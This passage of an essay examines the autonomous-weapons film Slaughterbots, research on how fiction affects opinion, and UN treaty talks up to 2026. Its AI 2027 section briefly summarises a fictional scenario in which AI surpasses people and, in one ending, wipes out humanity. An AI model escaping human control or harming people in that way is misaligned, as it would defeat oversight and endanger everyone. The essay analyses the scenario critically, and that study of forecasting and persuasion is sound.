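A viewer can believe everything in the film without having to conclude that governments should ban autonomous weapons. Nicholas Weaver, the security researcher who put the price of a drone at $200, writes that he fears "the slaughterbots are coming", but he wants research into defences. He proposes many small government grants so that manufacturers can produce anti-drone systems quickly when the need arises. The systems couldn't be secret, because the authorities would have to spread them over cities and carry them in police cars. Marks also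 trusts in newer technology, while Lee wants armies to follow the existing laws of war.

The first film gives viewers little help in choosing between these, because it shows only a world with no treaty and no working defences. Wright makes the missing case for a ban. He concedes that no ban is watertight and that terrorists might still get some weapons, but argues that a ban would prevent large stockpiles by forcing governments to limit manufacture. He adds that the landmine treaty has halved the estimated number of casualties, and that some countries outside it, such as the United States, now behave as if they had joined. His argument fits the plot, in which the killers turn a mass-produced military weapon on civilians. Russell made a similar case in interviews, but in his closing appeal he goes straight from the danger to the need to act.

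He was also less hopeful than he sounded. About three weeks after the premiere, he told Crowder that the chance of a ban within a decade was less than even. An appeal can be worth making at those odds, but viewers who heard that there was an "opportunity to prevent" this future might have wanted to know how likely he thought a ban was. Nearly nine years later, Kritski and Almeida wrote that there was still no global control on autonomous weapons.

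FLI's sequel is more specific than the first film. It offers the Red Cross's proposed treaty, which Jones called "a concrete path" out of the danger, so viewers at least know what they are being asked to support.

### Why tell it as a story

A technical report could have avoided all these problems, but very few people would have read it. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) says that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist and potentially misleading, yet he argues that public engagement with such a complex subject depends on "evocative stories", which give people a way into the debate.

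In *Slaughterbots*, people buy the robots, describe an enemy and release them. Amandeep Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, was describing a different scenario when he announced at the Geneva talks that "the robots are not taking over the world", a line that opens Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I*. The film seems to have helped people see the difference, since Russell noticed that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in press illustrations of the subject.

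The palm-sized drone in Slaughterbots represents the technology far better than a humanoid robot does, but it may still mislead people about the size of these weapons, because real ones such as the Kargu are much larger.

Viewers can easily mistake a scene for a likely one because it is easy to picture. A storyteller can also leave out everyone who would object, which a debater can't do. Scharre could ask Russell about chicken wire as a defense, but nobody in the film's lecture hall gets to ask such a question.

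Writers at HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, worry more about where dramatic images direct attention. HIIG's *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026) criticises a *Der Spiegel* cover story that portrayed AI as a potential "killing machine", and treats AI as a question of responsibility instead. Another HIIG article argues more broadly that science fiction distracts people from the ethical and legal questions AI already raises. This objection applies more strongly to the Terminator films than to *Slaughterbots*, which at least points viewers towards a legal question that diplomats were discussing the same week.

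### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is an attempt to combine a story with estimates of how likely it is. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds AI that far surpasses people. In one ending the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the developers slow down and keep control. The subject is very different from small drones, but like the Slaughterbots films, it is a frightening fictional story about a technology that its authors believe is close.

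*AI 2027* included explicit forecasts alongside its story and explained the models behind them, so critics had something definite to attack. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticized the model behind the dates in detail, and the authors accepted some of the criticisms and made corrections. They have since moved their dates both later and earlier. *Slaughterbots* came with no such forecasts, and anyone who wanted to check the executive's $25 million claim had to start by guessing what a drone would cost.

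This largely answers the complaint about likelihood, at least for readers who look at the forecasts. The authors also say they are trying to predict events and don't recommend either ending, so critics have less of a gap between danger and remedy to object to.

Vividness is still a problem, because detail makes a long chain of dated events more convincing even though the whole chain is less likely than any single event in it. Many people took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. AI 2027 was named for the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but the median estimates behind it were later, and they were less widely known than the title.

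FLI could have done something similar in 2017. A seven-minute film has no room for a table of probabilities, but this one gave viewers a web address. The campaigners used that site for a fictional company's sales brochure, when they could have published their estimates of the drones' price and range, and of how many would get past a city's defences.

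## What fiction does to opinion and policy

The makers of *Slaughterbots* and the critics who call it fearmongering both assume that a frightening film can change what viewers think. Political scientists and psychologists have tested that assumption with other stories and mostly found weaker or stranger effects than either side would expect.

### "Killer robots" in surveys

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published the most relevant experiment in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about their views on autonomous weapons and about which Hollywood films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had fictional robots in mind when they were asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling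 the weapons "killer robots" changed attitudes.

The researchers report on Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, that neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first. This was true only of the most devoted fans, who are too few to change the average.

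Young and Carpenter's result for the reminder is better evidence about cause than their result for habitual viewing. They controlled who got the reminder but not who had spent years watching robot films, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy such films more. Surveys about other technologies have found the reverse, with frequent viewers of science fiction more favorable to artificial intelligence and gene editing.

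The experiment is also a weak test of an advocacy film. With about 500 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of six percentage points, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Asking people whether they have seen *The Terminator* also reminds them of something they already know, whereas *Slaughterbots* showed most of its viewers a weapon they had never thought about. But the experiment does weaken the claim that Americans oppose these weapons because Hollywood scared them. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

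Carpenter had already tested the campaigners' language in 2013, a few months after the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A writer at Forbes had accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics", and Carpenter reasoned that the name "killer robots" could be a scare tactic only if it scared people more than a dull name would. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 US citizens, half got questions in dry military language and half got questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". She reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the difference between the two groups' answers was within the margin of error. With either wording, a majority opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% of the whole sample strongly opposed them. A majority also supported a campaign to ban them.

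Carpenter gathered from talking to campaigners that they had chosen the name mainly to attract journalists, and she thought it had worked. One reader of her post worried instead that a comic-book name would let opponents belittle the issue. She had considered that too, and found little effect in either direction.

Opinion on these weapons can still change. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, accepted that Carpenter had shown widespread opposition in principle. But in his own research, described in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. *Slaughterbots* shows its audience victims and a salesman. If a general told the same people that the enemy already has such drones, that might reverse much of the film's effect on their opinion.

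### Stories that people watched or read

Other researchers have studied fiction itself. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on dystopian stories, the genre of *The Hunger Games*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no sign that the stories reduced trust in politics or confidence that citizens can change anything, although most people would predict that they would.

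Jones and Paris's study is the best evidence here that a grim story can shift political attitudes, but they did not measure support for a treaty, and *Slaughterbots*, unlike the usual dystopia, has no rebel hero. Their result should make advocates a little nervous, because people can come away from a story believing something its makers never intended.

The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, which was associated with a stronger sense of connection to them. A film can therefore also make a strange technology more familiar. Viewers of *Slaughterbots* may likewise have learned what a small autonomous weapon is, whatever they concluded about a ban.

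More recent work distinguishes what people can imagine from what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after chatbots had become common. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what would probably happen.

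The students easily imagined bad futures. Many thought of the Terminator first, and about a third used a film title as shorthand, with one answering "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, mentioning better healthcare and education but few details. The students seldom took the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real.

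If viewers treat *Slaughterbots* the same way, they will discount the massacre and keep some of the worry. But Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group that grew up without these films, and a student who mentions the Terminator may be using it to illustrate a fear that came from somewhere else.

None of these researchers showed anyone *Slaughterbots*. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film, read the same argument, or watch an unrelated film, then ask all three groups about the danger and about a treaty. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

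### *The Day After*

People who think a frightening film can do good can cite a famous precedent, *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear war that destroys Kansas City and devastates the nearby town of Lawrence. ABC broadcast it in the United States on 20 November 1983 to an audience of about 100 million. Pollsters who questioned Americans before and after the broadcast mostly found little change in their views on nuclear policy.

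President Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983, before it aired, and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". Admirers of the film often link it to the treaty he signed with the Soviet Union four years later, which eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan, but weaker evidence that it changed his policy. In the same entry he concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, and he didn't know whether the film would help the anti-nuclear movement. Within days of the broadcast, American missiles began arriving in West Germany as planned. Reagan had already disliked nuclear weapons for years. That autumn a NATO exercise also seems to have alarmed the Soviet leadership, and he was troubled when he learned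 of it. The 1987 treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not come to power until 1985.

*Slaughterbots* had a harder task in some ways than *The Day After*, ABC's film about nuclear war. Americans in 1983 already knew what a nuclear weapon was and that thousands existed, so ABC didn't have to convince them that the danger was real.

### Polls and press pictures

The polling company Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons before and after the film's release. In January 2017, 56% of people across 23 countries opposed their use in war. In December 2018, 61% did across 26 countries. The film may have contributed to the rise, but the list of countries had changed, and people had heard plenty about AI and drones in the meantime. Most people were already opposed before the film existed, which limits how much of the opposition it could have caused.

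Russell's claim that stills from Slaughterbots began to replace Terminators in the press is more modest and more plausible. But it is one interested observer's impression, not a count, and Young and Carpenter still found Terminator pictures on news stories about a treaty when they described their experiment. The Budapest students also thought of the Terminator years after Slaughterbots came out, though the interviewers were asking about AI in general.

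The press now has pictures of real weapons to choose from. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which reports on the treaty talks of November 2026, uses a photograph of a Ukrainian long-range attack drone at launch but still has "killer robots" in its headline.

### The treaty talks since 2017

The CCW's expert group kept meeting after the film's premiere in Geneva, but its members did not agree to negotiate a treaty. FLI timed the sequel to influence the review conference of December 2021, which also ended without a mandate for negotiations.

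Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law. Stop Killer Robots (2023), as the campaign is now called, reported that Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". That December the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

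Support has stayed high since. In November 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The full Assembly then confirmed it with 166 votes in favour (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). The resolution opened consultations in New York to every UN member.

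A year later the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions show what most governments want, but they don't ban any weapons.

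Within the CCW, nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Seventh Review Conference followed, opening in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations, and a clear majority of states supported a plan to agree a binding protocol by 2028.

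Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan shrank. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is hardly neutral, but his account is detailed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.

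At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

Governments and campaigners disagree about how much this matters. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" because states can now begin drafting. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces that statement beside a news report that nearly 100 countries had wanted talks on a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed. Max Tegmark of FLI complained to the Associated Press that states had agreed only to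 talk "for the 14th year". The campaigners have the better case, since Guterres wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026 and governments have not agreed to negotiate one.

### Looking for the film's effect

It is hard to tell from this history whether the film influenced policy. Governments had set up the expert group in 2016, before the film existed, and the first General Assembly resolution came six years after it. Those six years also included the reports from Libya and the war in Ukraine, and campaigners and the Red Cross were lobbying governments directly. Any of these could have changed a foreign ministry's position, and there is no comparison group of otherwise similar countries that missed the film.

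The lack of a treaty is equally poor evidence that the film failed. The CCW decides by consensus, so even if the film had persuaded a hundred governments but not Russia or the United States, the talks could still have produced the text of 21 November.

Private records might show more about how such films affect policymakers. Reagan, for example, described in his diary how *The Day After* affected him on the day he saw it. The best-known diplomatic reaction to *Slaughterbots* came from the Russian ambassador, who, by Russell's account, dismissed it as science fiction.
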